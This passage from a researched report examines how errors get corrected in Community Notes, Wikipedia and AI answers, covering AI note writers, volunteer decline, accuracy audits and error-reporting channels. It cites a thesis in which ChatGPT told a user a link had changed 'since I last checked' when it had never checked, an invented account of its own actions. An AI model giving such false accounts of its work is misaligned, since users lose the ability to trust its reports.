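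Raters kept the mistaken version from appearing, but they also blocked the accurate notes. Fifty-one of the 60 notes debunked the claim, including 13 that AI accounts had written alone, and none became visible. Most had plenty of ratings, but raters from the two sides didn't agree on them. More drafts, even fast ones, wouldn't have solved this problem.

DiResta later built an AI note writer and found reliable evidence harder to get than she had expected. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. When they do, her bot can't use an election official's explanation of an incident until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it somewhere the bot can read. The 29 professionals interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw AI note writers as a help to their work but not a replacement for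 it.

### Cheap drafts and scarce ratings

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, discards most of the notes it drafts. Over four weeks in June 2026, it received 682,889 posts from the longest list. Software filtered out most of them as unlikely to end up with a visible note. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 of the rest and submitted notes on 8,981. Notes became visible on 946 posts, about one in every 81 for which it had drafted notes.

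X can buy more computer time for drafting notes, but rating them depends on volunteers. The Community Writer is designed to use as little of the volunteers' time as possible. It checks its notes' ratings every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if it looks very likely to fail. Miller and colleagues report that it produced 52% of visible notes while using 22% of all ratings, which is nearly four times as many visible notes per rating as all other writers combined.

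Many proposed notes still get too few ratings for a verdict. The R Street Institute counted 7,040 such notes written by AI and projected that 6,193 of them would appear if enough people rated them. That projection is probably too high, because it assumes that these notes would do as well as those that got a verdict. Raters may have skipped some of them for good reason. Others would deadlock, and the success rate used in the projection excludes deadlocked notes.

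More AI notes haven't ended the shortage of notes on false election claims either. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the company NewsGuard found in October 2026 that 93.1% of false claims about the American midterms carried no note on X.

### Do AI writers crowd people out?

AI accounts wrote 12.7% of all proposed notes in March 2026, and their share of visible notes then grew quickly. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. It described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta had found that X itself ran the six dominant accounts. X's software now writes about half of the notes that readers see, though its staff still can't edit other people's notes.

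People might stop writing notes if a bot usually writes one first. The R Street data seem reassuring, because people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout the study. The lowest figure is for March, which the data cover only up to the 23rd. But the study ended just before the AI share of visible notes reached half, so the data can't show whether people wrote fewer notes after that.

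Miller and colleagues also describe AI writing as adding to human work. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no human proposal, which they attribute to contributors seeing the AI note and deciding not to write another. But AI notes could equally be crowding out human ones, since some of those contributors might have written a note if the AI hadn't. X could find out by withholding AI notes from a random set of posts and counting how many people write their own.

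Their other figures suggest that human output has fallen slightly. The number of notes becoming visible each day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and September 2026. If people wrote 48% of them, the highest share consistent with the June figures, the number of visible human notes fell by about 11% (1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89). AI writers may not be the cause. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month was already mostly falling in 2025. In another article, it described research showing that note requests, writing and rating all declined in the three months after Grok's launch. People may have started asking Grok instead, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

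A small group of people dominated Community Notes before AI did. In 2024 the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes. But they were separate people who could notice different things and make different mistakes. Mahadevan's *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* reports that most of the eight leading bots use Grok, so they may well share its blind spots. People still find posts that AI writers miss. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

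## Who does the unpaid work of correcting, and what do they miss?

AI accounts can draft correction notes, but people still have to rate them, and people also make most of the difficult judgements on Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. These volunteers are few compared with the readers who depend on them. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that Wikipedia has about 273,000 editors and 1.5 billion monthly readers, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center overview by Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), gives a figure of more than 600,000 active users. That figure includes every account with at least one edit in the past 30 days, so the difference probably comes from the counting rules.

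*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026) gives the best recent count of Community Notes contributors. In a typical month, about 40,000 people write at least one note, and about 605,000 write or rate one. About 5,000 people a day were editing OpenStreetMap in 2018, but that figure is old and daily, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

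### A few people do most of it

Since 2024, the top 1% of note writers have written 36% of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% have written half. Some of these prolific writers may be AI accounts. Mohammadi and colleagues also suspect that a program ran one account that had written 33,186 notes by January 2025, about 2% of the total. The account warned about cryptocurrency scams and always linked to the same antivirus website.

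English Wikipedia has become more dependent on its busiest editors. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) followed almost 25 years of edits. They report that since activity peaked around 2007, the number of people editing articles each month has fallen by 69% and the number of edits by 55%. These figures imply that the average remaining editor makes about 45% more edits. The share of active users who take part in policy discussions fell from a peak of 7% to 0.8% in June 2025.

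The study leaves out people who edit without logging in, and it probably understates how much they do. It attributes 1.28% of 18.2 billion edits to them, but that total would mean about 24 edits a second since 2001, and Seets and colleagues give 5.7 a second for 2024. If the average since 2001 were 5.7, the same number of anonymous edits would be about 5% of the total. These editors often fix one error they happened to see and never come back, so they matter more to error correction than you would expect from how many edits they make.

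### Why people bother

One reason people correct errors without pay is that they can see the result. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, says in a personal essay that he is motivated by people reading what he writes and by seeing its impact. Wikipedia editors see that result within seconds, but most Community Notes writers never do.

Standing among other volunteers matters too. Reeves and colleagues cite research on citizen-science projects in which recognition helped keep people taking part. But recognition can also hinder volunteers' work. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study which found that contributors became more active and wrote more neutrally after X stopped linking their notes to their public profiles. Someone who corrects a popular account may well prefer that its followers don't know who did it.

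Mappers have local knowledge and often a practical reason to record it. Someone who marks a footpath near home as closed will probably use the map again.

In Community Notes, many people want to correct their political opponents. Allen, Martel and Rand found in 2022 that contributors were more likely to judge a post misleading if it came from the other side. The prolific note writers who spoke to Indicator mostly said they wanted to make the internet slightly better, and the same person can have both motives.

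Partisan motives help people find errors. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others did, with no notable loss of quality. These motives do more harm when notes are rated, because the same people mark down accurate notes by their opponents. They also don't help with politically neutral errors, such as a wrong date in an article about a beetle.

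### Does getting published keep people writing?

Newcomers to Community Notes are leaving sooner. According to Indicator, 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. The share of notes that X displayed also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. People may be giving up because their notes aren't shown.

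People who write good notes may also be more committed, so comparing published writers with unpublished ones can't show whether publication makes people more likely to write again. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. X displays notes that score above 0.4. A first note that scores 0.42 is probably about as good as one that scores 0.38, so if writers just above the cut-off are clearly more likely to write again than those just below it, publication is the likely cause.

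Scores change as ratings arrive, which complicates the comparison. Some notes that ended below 0.4 had been visible for a while. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

$$\text{effect of publication} = \frac{\text{jump in the share who write again}}{\text{jump in the share ever published}}$$

The share of writers who wrote again jumped by about 5 percentage points at the cut-off. The share of notes that had ever appeared also jumped, from less than half just below the cut-off to more than 90% just above it. If that second jump was about 0.5, publication raised the share who wrote again by about 10 points (5 ÷ 0.5). The full calculation gives 9.6 points, on top of the 69% who would have written again anyway.

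That would be a large effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The sample had more than 134,000 first-time authors, but only about 10,000 had scores close enough to the cut-off to be useful.

An earlier version of the study found that publication made people 5% more likely to write again. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-wrote the study, reported in Indicator that this appeared to confirm that publication motivates writers. The updated version calls any positive effect "unclear". Mohammadi and colleagues still give the 5% figure in their review, which is another example of a copy keeping a claim that its source has revised.

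The test also covers only a person's first note, so it can't show what happens after ten unseen notes in a row, which is a more common experience. During a short period in May 2025 when X showed no notes, the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. This suggests that visibility matters to many people, though some of those who kept writing may not have noticed that the notes had gone.

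### What nobody is watching

Volunteers work on subjects that already get attention. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, people edited the Wikipedia article 2,857 times in 24 hours. The most edited English article, with more than 59,000 edits, is a list of professional wrestling personnel. Reeves and colleagues cite a study which found that half of all articles never improve in quality over the long term. Retracted papers also get little attention, and citations to them lasted a median of 3.68 years.

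Contributors on X wrote 90 notes on Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, and none had appeared when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their review. Contributors tend to choose posts by accounts with large followings, while professional fact-checkers more often choose smaller accounts. Checking large accounts first makes sense if the aim is to reduce exposure to errors. But ordinary readers most need help with claims that take a lot of effort to check, and raters tend to skip those, according to research that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite.

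The gaps between languages are larger. About 45% of Wikipedia's active users work on the English edition, which leaves roughly 330,000 for the other 341 languages. That averages fewer than 1,000 each, and most have far fewer because big editions such as German and French take a large part of the total. An edition's article count is a poor guide to how well volunteers maintain it. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has more than six million articles, second only to English, because a program called Lsjbot creates them. The edition has relatively few active users to notice errors.

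A few people can also take control of a small edition. Shi and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and colleagues on how this lets misinformation persist. The best-known case is Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators held power for about a decade and slanted articles towards nationalism, including those on the country's fascist regime in the Second World War. The usual defences don't help against this, because an administrator can revert an accurate correction as easily as an obscenity and can block the person who made it, so a count of fast reverts would make such an edition look well protected.

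Community Notes have a similar problem with languages. By January 2025, contributors had written notes in 103 languages, but only 16% of them had used more than one. A note in a less common language can appear only if enough raters with opposing views can read it. Mohammadi and colleagues analyzed topics and sources only for the English notes, so outsiders know less about the rest.

Maps have more gaps in regions with few volunteers, because fewer people are there to add a road or notice when a flood removes it. Remote volunteers can draw missing roads from aerial photographs, but they can't tell from a photograph that a bridge has a weight limit or that a clinic has closed. An area can therefore look well mapped after a burst of remote work, then go out of date because nobody there is fixing the map.

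An error on an obscure page used to do limited harm because few people saw it. It can do more harm now because a chatbot can repeat it to people who have never heard of the page.

### Fewer visits, fewer editors?

Henner (2026) explains in *Wikipedia at 25* that Wikipedia has usually gained new editors when readers noticed an error or a gap in an article and clicked "edit". A reader who finds the same error in an AI answer has no edit button to click. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes a similar warning from the Wikimedia Foundation that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

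The first step, fewer visits, is well supported. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. Its 2026–27 plan says the flow of readers from Google is in "structural decline", but gives no new percentage. A volunteer's analysis in The Signpost, using page views up to March 2026, found falls of 43% to 85% in mathematics, the physical sciences and technology. Biographies and geography fell by less than 10% in half of the languages examined. AI answers could well have caused this pattern, since people can easily ask a chatbot to explain a theorem, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

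Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, did separate one AI product from other causes. Google introduced AI Overviews to American users in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until 2025. The researchers compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German. Average monthly visits per article fell from 4,222.1 to 3,559.1 in English and from 624.5 to 556.8 in German. The extra fall in English was

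$$1 - \frac{3{,}559.1 / 4{,}222.1}{556.8 / 624.5} \approx 5.5\%$$

A comparison with French articles gave 4.8%. Traffic to the English articles fell 15.7% in total, so about two thirds of the fall had causes that also affected German articles, such as the time of year and perhaps the use of chatbots. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than 5%. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

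The evidence that fewer readers lead to fewer editors is much weaker. A 5% fall in visits doesn't have to mean a 5% fall in new editors, because many of the lost visits were probably quick checks of a single fact by people who were unlikely to edit.

Early research found that ChatGPT had little effect on Wikipedia editing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six language editions from countries with access to ChatGPT with six from countries without it, and found no significant drop in use or editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared individual articles with versions written by GPT-3.5. After ChatGPT's launch, recent, popular articles that resembled the GPT-3.5 versions lost views relative to those that didn't. They also received about seven fewer edits a month in their first six months, but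 that difference could be due to chance.

Even the direction of that result is hard to interpret. The gap opened because edits to the dissimilar articles increased, while edits to the similar ones barely changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the dissimilar articles probably included many about later events, which attract edits anyway. Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in discussion and policy work after ChatGPT's launch, but they measured that work relative to article edits, so they wouldn't have detected a change if both had fallen together.

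The clearest damage has been to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes several studies that used comparisons designed to isolate ChatGPT's effect and found a sharp fall in questions after its release. But on Stack Overflow a question is a contribution, and programmers who get an answer from a chatbot have no reason to post a question. Wikipedia's editors have other reasons to write. Activity can also increase. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit rose after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

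Wikipedia's shortage of newcomers is also older than ChatGPT. Henner reports that new registrations across the foundation's projects fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, from 317,000 a month to 202,000. He blames a broader change in how young people find information and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". In a March bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote that the drop in readers is affecting new accounts and contributions. That is plausible, but the foundation didn't say how much of the loss is due to AI. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so someone could estimate this better by repeating the AI Overviews comparison with edits and first-time editors instead of visits.

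AI can strain volunteers even if none of them leave. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites evidence that a growing share of new Wikipedia articles contains AI-generated text, and that AI tools make complex editing tasks easier to start but leave editors to check the results. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to block AI-generated text, which gives patrollers another rule to enforce.

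## Who can tell that an AI answer is wrong?

When someone pastes AI-generated text into a Wikipedia article, patrollers can find it in the article's history. Most AI answers, however, appear only on one person's screen. The company may keep a copy, but other readers can't look it up, and there are no earlier versions to compare it with.

### Ten thousand readers without a shared page

Suppose one Wikipedia reader in 1,000 would recognize a certain error and fix it. The error would last for about 1,000 views on average before it was corrected for everyone. Now suppose a chatbot gives the same false claim to 10,000 people. About ten of them recognize it, but each can only disregard their own answer, and the other 9,990 never learn that it was wrong. The ten don't know about each other, so none of them can tell whether the error is widespread or a one-off.

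AI answers also vary with the wording of the question, and sometimes without any change in it. Google shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results, and TechBriefly (2026) reports that the same search can produce a different one seconds later. Someone who tries to confirm an error may therefore get a correct answer. If a false claim appears in a share $p$ of the answers to a question, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

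$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5% and 200,000 people ask the question, 10,000 of them receive the false claim. A researcher who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it, and would have to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Latency is hard to define for errors in AI answers. An error on Wikipedia starts with one dated edit and ends with another, but an AI error might go from 5% of answers to 2% after a model update, becoming rarer without being corrected. Outsiders also can't work out how many people saw the error, because only the company knows how many asked. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, adjusting a model for one subject often distorts its answers on others, whereas fixing Wikipedia's article on Kant can't damage the one on Hume.

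### Three tests and five error rates

Outsiders mostly estimate error rates by putting questions to the AI themselves. The largest test by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For this test, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes the company Oumi's test of Google searches.

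| Test | Sample | Judge | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 news answers, May–June 2025 | Journalists | Any significant problem | 45% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | Same answers | Journalists | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | AI model, with human checks on a sample | Cited pages don't clearly support the claim | 11% of claims |
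| Oumi, in The Star | 4,326 searches, Gemini 3 | AI tools | Inaccurate result | 9% of searches |
| Oumi, in TechSpot | Same test | AI tools | Overview doesn't match its sources | 56% of searches |

The 45% includes answers with any kind of significant problem, not just false ones. The journalists rated each answer, without knowing which assistant wrote it, on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether it contained opinions added by the assistant. Sourcing problems, which include giving no source at all, were the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for many of these, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the others.

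The test may have made sourcing look somewhat worse than it normally is, because every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material. The judges also worked for news organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers. But many of the errors were factual. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

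Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported Xu and colleagues' result as one claim in nine. Xu and colleagues used software that typed each search letter by letter into a fresh browser, so that Google would be less likely to block it as a bot. An AI model then split the summaries into individual claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to Google.

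Just over half of the searches were about sports, because the sample came from Google's list of trending topics. The result may not hold for the questions people usually ask.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

For 7.0% of the claims in that study, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. Only the contradicted claims come close to being shown false, and even then the cited page could be wrong instead.

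Many unsupported claims were probably true. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims. Google had taken the forecasts from a live feed, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, often hours or days later.

The researchers also didn't read cited pages on social media or video sites. About 60% of the claims that were missing from the cited pages or contradicted by them came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If the unread pages supported all these claims, the overall rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That figure is too low, because a video that supports a claim doesn't remove the contradiction in another cited source. Counting all the contradicted claims gives a minimum of about 6.7%, which would still include some claims based on outdated weather information.

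A claim can also be supported by its cited source and still be false. In February 2025 an AI Overview stated that microscopic bees power computers, and cited an April Fools' article. That claim would pass the check that Xu and colleagues used. They found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of the cited sites and how faithfully the overviews reflected them, so choosing better sources won't by itself make the overviews more faithful.

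Oumi found that when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, the share of inaccurate results fell from 15% to 9%, but mismatches between overviews and their sources rose from 37% to 56%. The links therefore became less useful for checking the answers. Google objected that the benchmark, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers. Those errors could distort either accuracy figure, but they are less likely to explain the improvement, because Oumi tested both models on the same benchmark.

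Oumi's 56% can be reconciled with the 11% from Xu and colleagues because the two figures use different units. Xu and colleagues counted individual claims, and an average overview contains about 13. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58% had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to Oumi's figure, but the match may be partly luck because the searches and definitions differed.

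### Newer models

In the BBC's own tests, the share of AI answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, given samples of 362 and 237 answers. The comparison may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used only free ones. But the second round was also easier, because it had fewer questions about breaking news.

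The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no later round seems to have come out. Publications were still using the 2025 figures the following summer, for instance Advanced Television in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures were already ageing when the study appeared in October 2025, because OpenAI had by then replaced the model behind free ChatGPT.

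A smaller test from August 2026 gives a more favorable impression of recent chatbots. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) found that the chatbots mostly debunked such claims but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. People see those summaries without choosing to use AI, so the summaries may well reach more people than the chatbots do.

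The same week, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims from the internet, in some cases after its fact-checkers had published a correction. Newer models seem to make fewer factual errors when researchers repeat the same test, but they still make enough that someone has to look for them.

### Whether users notice

A reader's simplest check is to open the cited source. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey on news, 42% of chatbot users say they always or often click through to the original news source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder reports 4% from the same survey, under a heading to the effect that almost nobody clicks, but that figure is a share of everyone surveyed. The two figures are consistent, since only about 10% of people get news from chatbots in a given week, and 42% of 10% is 4.2%. The lower figure is low mainly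 because most people don't use chatbots for news.

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how careful they are when asked. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Agarwal and Sen recorded actual behaviour and found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. In some of those cases, the summary was right and the reader didn't need to click.

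Checking an answer also takes much more work than opening a link. Journalists in the EBU and BBC test said that checking a single response could take several hours. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people say they verify AI answers, especially on health or politics. They can hardly be doing it that thoroughly.

A confident tone gives readers less reason to check an answer. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites research in which people based their trust in AI on fluency and apparent authority, and often overlooked accuracy when nobody corrected the answer. According to the same paper, no one has yet tested whether AI errors persuade people more than other false information does. A BBC survey found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

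A confident error can mislead a user who was right. In the EBU and BBC test, a Finnish journalist asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had been stuck there for nine months, but Gemini replied that none had and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. A refusal to answer would at least have sent the user elsewhere, but refusals have become rare. The assistants declined only 17 of the test's 3,113 questions.

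These studies show how people check answers and what they trust, but not how many false answers they catch. To measure that, researchers could give people answers with known errors, as Magnus gave false claims to Wikipedia's editors, and count how many errors they report. I guess the number would be low for unfamiliar subjects, since the person asking usually doesn't know enough to spot the mistake.

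Even a user who notices an error may blame the news source for it. In a BBC survey reported by Press Gazette, 35% of British adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. But the BBC can't change a chatbot's summary when someone complains about it, much as OpenStreetMap couldn't change Facebook's maps when people complained to it about them.

### Who is looking

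The person or firm that an answer describes knows best whether it is wrong and has the strongest motive to get it corrected. Some go to court, and in 2026 a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). But they can only object to answers they have seen. Large firms can pay for monitoring from companies such as Profound, whose *Where do inaccurate AI claims come from?* analyzes 158,000 claims made by AI systems. Private individuals without such monitoring have to guess what strangers are asking AI systems about them.

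Journalists and fact-checkers tend to start from false stories already circulating, or from an idea that would make a good article. TechSpot describes a BBC journalist who put false information in a blog post and later found Google repeating it. Such tests can expose a weakness that affects many answers, but they provide little evidence of how often it causes errors in practice. A few public databases also collect reports of AI failures, mostly ones that have already attracted attention.

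Researchers can check more answers, but only to the questions on their list. Xu and colleagues ran every search from servers in Virginia in a browser with no history, so they couldn't see how answers vary with location or search history. They describe their work as a single 40-day snapshot that took substantial engineering effort, and they want Google to give independent researchers direct access for audits.

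The companies are in a far better position to spot errors than any of these groups, and in some ways than Wikipedia's patrollers. Google says more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews. A provider could compare thousands of answers to the same question to find contradictions, and search for conversations in which users said the answer was wrong. If ten people out of 10,000 object to the same claim, only the company can see that they made the same objection. It could also save each cited page as it stood when the model wrote the answer, which would avoid the problem with the weather forecasts.

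Outsiders know little about how much of this the companies do. TechBriefly reports that in Google's internal assessments, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without Google Search, but that figure doesn't measure errors in live answers. Searching private conversations also reduces users' privacy, even when software does the reading. A company that finds a pattern still has to decide whether to act on it, as it does with a user's report.

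### Errors that nobody is likely to find

Searching a company's logs for patterns works best when answers conflict or users complain. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the people who ask have no reason to doubt it, the logs will look normal. Automatically checking the answer against a source won't help if the source contains the same error.

Suppose a chatbot tells a gardener to plant a local variety of yam too deep. The answer doesn't mention a person or firm that might object. Journalists and researchers are unlikely to test it, especially if it is in a language with few speakers. If the crop fails, the gardener will probably blame the soil or the weather rather than the chatbot.

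Omissions are just as hard to find. An answer about a medicine might be accurate in every sentence but leave out a dangerous interaction with another drug, and a patient who has never heard of the interaction wouldn't know that anything was missing. Xu and colleagues tested only the claims that an overview contained, so their method would find no error in that answer. The journalists in the EBU and BBC test did check for omissions and found that 14% of answers significantly lacked context, but they were reading about news stories that their own organizations had covered.

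## What happens after someone reports a wrong AI answer?

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot's answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction. If she points this out, the chatbot will probably apologize and add the warning, but only in her conversation. A patient who asks later may get the same incomplete answer. To help that patient, she has to report the omission to the company, usually by pressing a thumbs-down button and typing a comment.

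### Where a report goes

ChatGPT has a thumbs-down button under each answer. OpenAI's help page explains how to use the button or a web form to report content that may break the company's terms or the law, but a factual error such as a wrong date for a battle doesn't break either. OpenAI also says its Model Quality team "may" review websites that people report and "may" apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on them. This is closer to error correction, but OpenAI doesn't commit to doing it.

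Under some privacy laws, people who find false claims about themselves can separately ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records that OpenAI considers correction requests "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". The technical condition is a major limit because removing a claim from a model is much harder than removing it from a web page.

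OpenAI can handle some privacy requests quickly. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists about 1.63 million data access requests in 2024, nearly all granted, with an average response time of less than 72 hours. But software can export someone's data automatically, so that response time is a poor guide to how long it takes to fix a false answer. Users can also appeal when OpenAI acts against their content or accounts, and OpenAI may give them its reasons. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent process for someone whose error report leads to nothing.

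Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* asks users to send feedback if something looks wrong, because feedback helps Google improve the feature "for everyone". Google takes legal removal requests through a separate form. Perplexity, an AI search company, gives the most useful instructions. Its help page *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, by Gomez, tells users to press a flag icon, open a support ticket or send an email. The report should include a link to the query, a description of the error and the result the user expected.

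Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok have rating buttons too. Microsoft also has a form for reporting concerns, and Anthropic and xAI accept privacy requests. In its privacy policy, Anthropic has offered to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, but warned that this may not be feasible.

When a user reports an ordinary factual error, none of the six companies seems to promise a reply by a set date, a reason for the decision or an appeal. They don't publish individual reports either, so other users can't find out whether somebody has already reported the same error. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that users have no channel for reporting harm from AI health advice. That is too strong, because the companies provide reporting buttons and forms, but he is right that outsiders have no record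 of what happens to a report.

One outside group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested ChatGPT's reporting system in field research and judged that it fell short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. The research concerned child safety, which a company has stronger reasons to take seriously than a wrong date.

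### Arguing with the chatbot

Many users complain to the chatbot instead of the company. Erdal's master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), analyzed conversations in which people challenged obvious errors. One user asked for a link to a laptop's driver page and got several that didn't work. ChatGPT apologized and suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked. Erdal calls this "performative accountability" because the model produces text that looks like an explanation without any memory of why it gave the earlier answer.

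Such replies can also mislead people about which answers a correction will affect. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT Acknowledges Giving Inaccurate Answer on Important Topic*, a user asked how to stop the model from repeating an error it had just admitted. ChatGPT had recommended sending feedback to OpenAI and offered to keep "refining responses in our discussions". Some chatbots remember things from a user's earlier conversations, but that doesn't change the answers other people get.

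Within a conversation, more detailed complaints work better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took an AI model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert errors into the answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive users' accounts was changed to delete every user's account.

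A model then tried to improve each answer, either without feedback or with a comment at one of three levels of detail. In the deleted accounts example, the vaguest comment might be "that's wrong". A more detailed one would point out that the command deletes every account, and the most detailed would explain how to restrict it to inactive ones. The researchers tested a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, and used a third model to judge whether the planted error was gone.

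| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Without feedback, Gemini left 13.7% of the errors in place. The vaguest comment reduced that to 10.3%, and the most detailed one to 4.4%. A thumbs-down alone is feedback of the vaguest kind, so Perplexity has good reason to ask users what result they expected. But users who can explain the fix already know the answer, and the people who don't know it, who would benefit most from the explanation, never see it.

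Feedback also helped in real conversations, raising the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because the AI judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check of that data.

A company can't change its answers for everyone in response to every complaint, either. An AI model classed only 47.9% of the real feedback as relevant to all users who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan.

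### From one conversation to every user

A company that accepts a report can make the repair in several places. Companies rarely publish repair times, so those below are rough estimates.

| Where | Time | Whom it reaches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Seconds | One user | The model may accept a false "correction" |
| A filter on a name or question | Hours to days | Everyone who uses the blocked wording | Good answers disappear, and other wordings get through |
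| A web page or search index | Days to weeks | Users of AI products that retrieve the page | Other pages may repeat the error |
| The system's instructions | Hours to days | All users of the product | Unrelated answers can change |
| An edit to the model's stored associations | Minutes, plus testing | All users of that model | Related facts may no longer fit together |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | All users of the new version | The model may get other questions wrong |

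Filters are crude because they act on words instead of facts. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Even a deliberate filter on a name would affect everyone who has that name.

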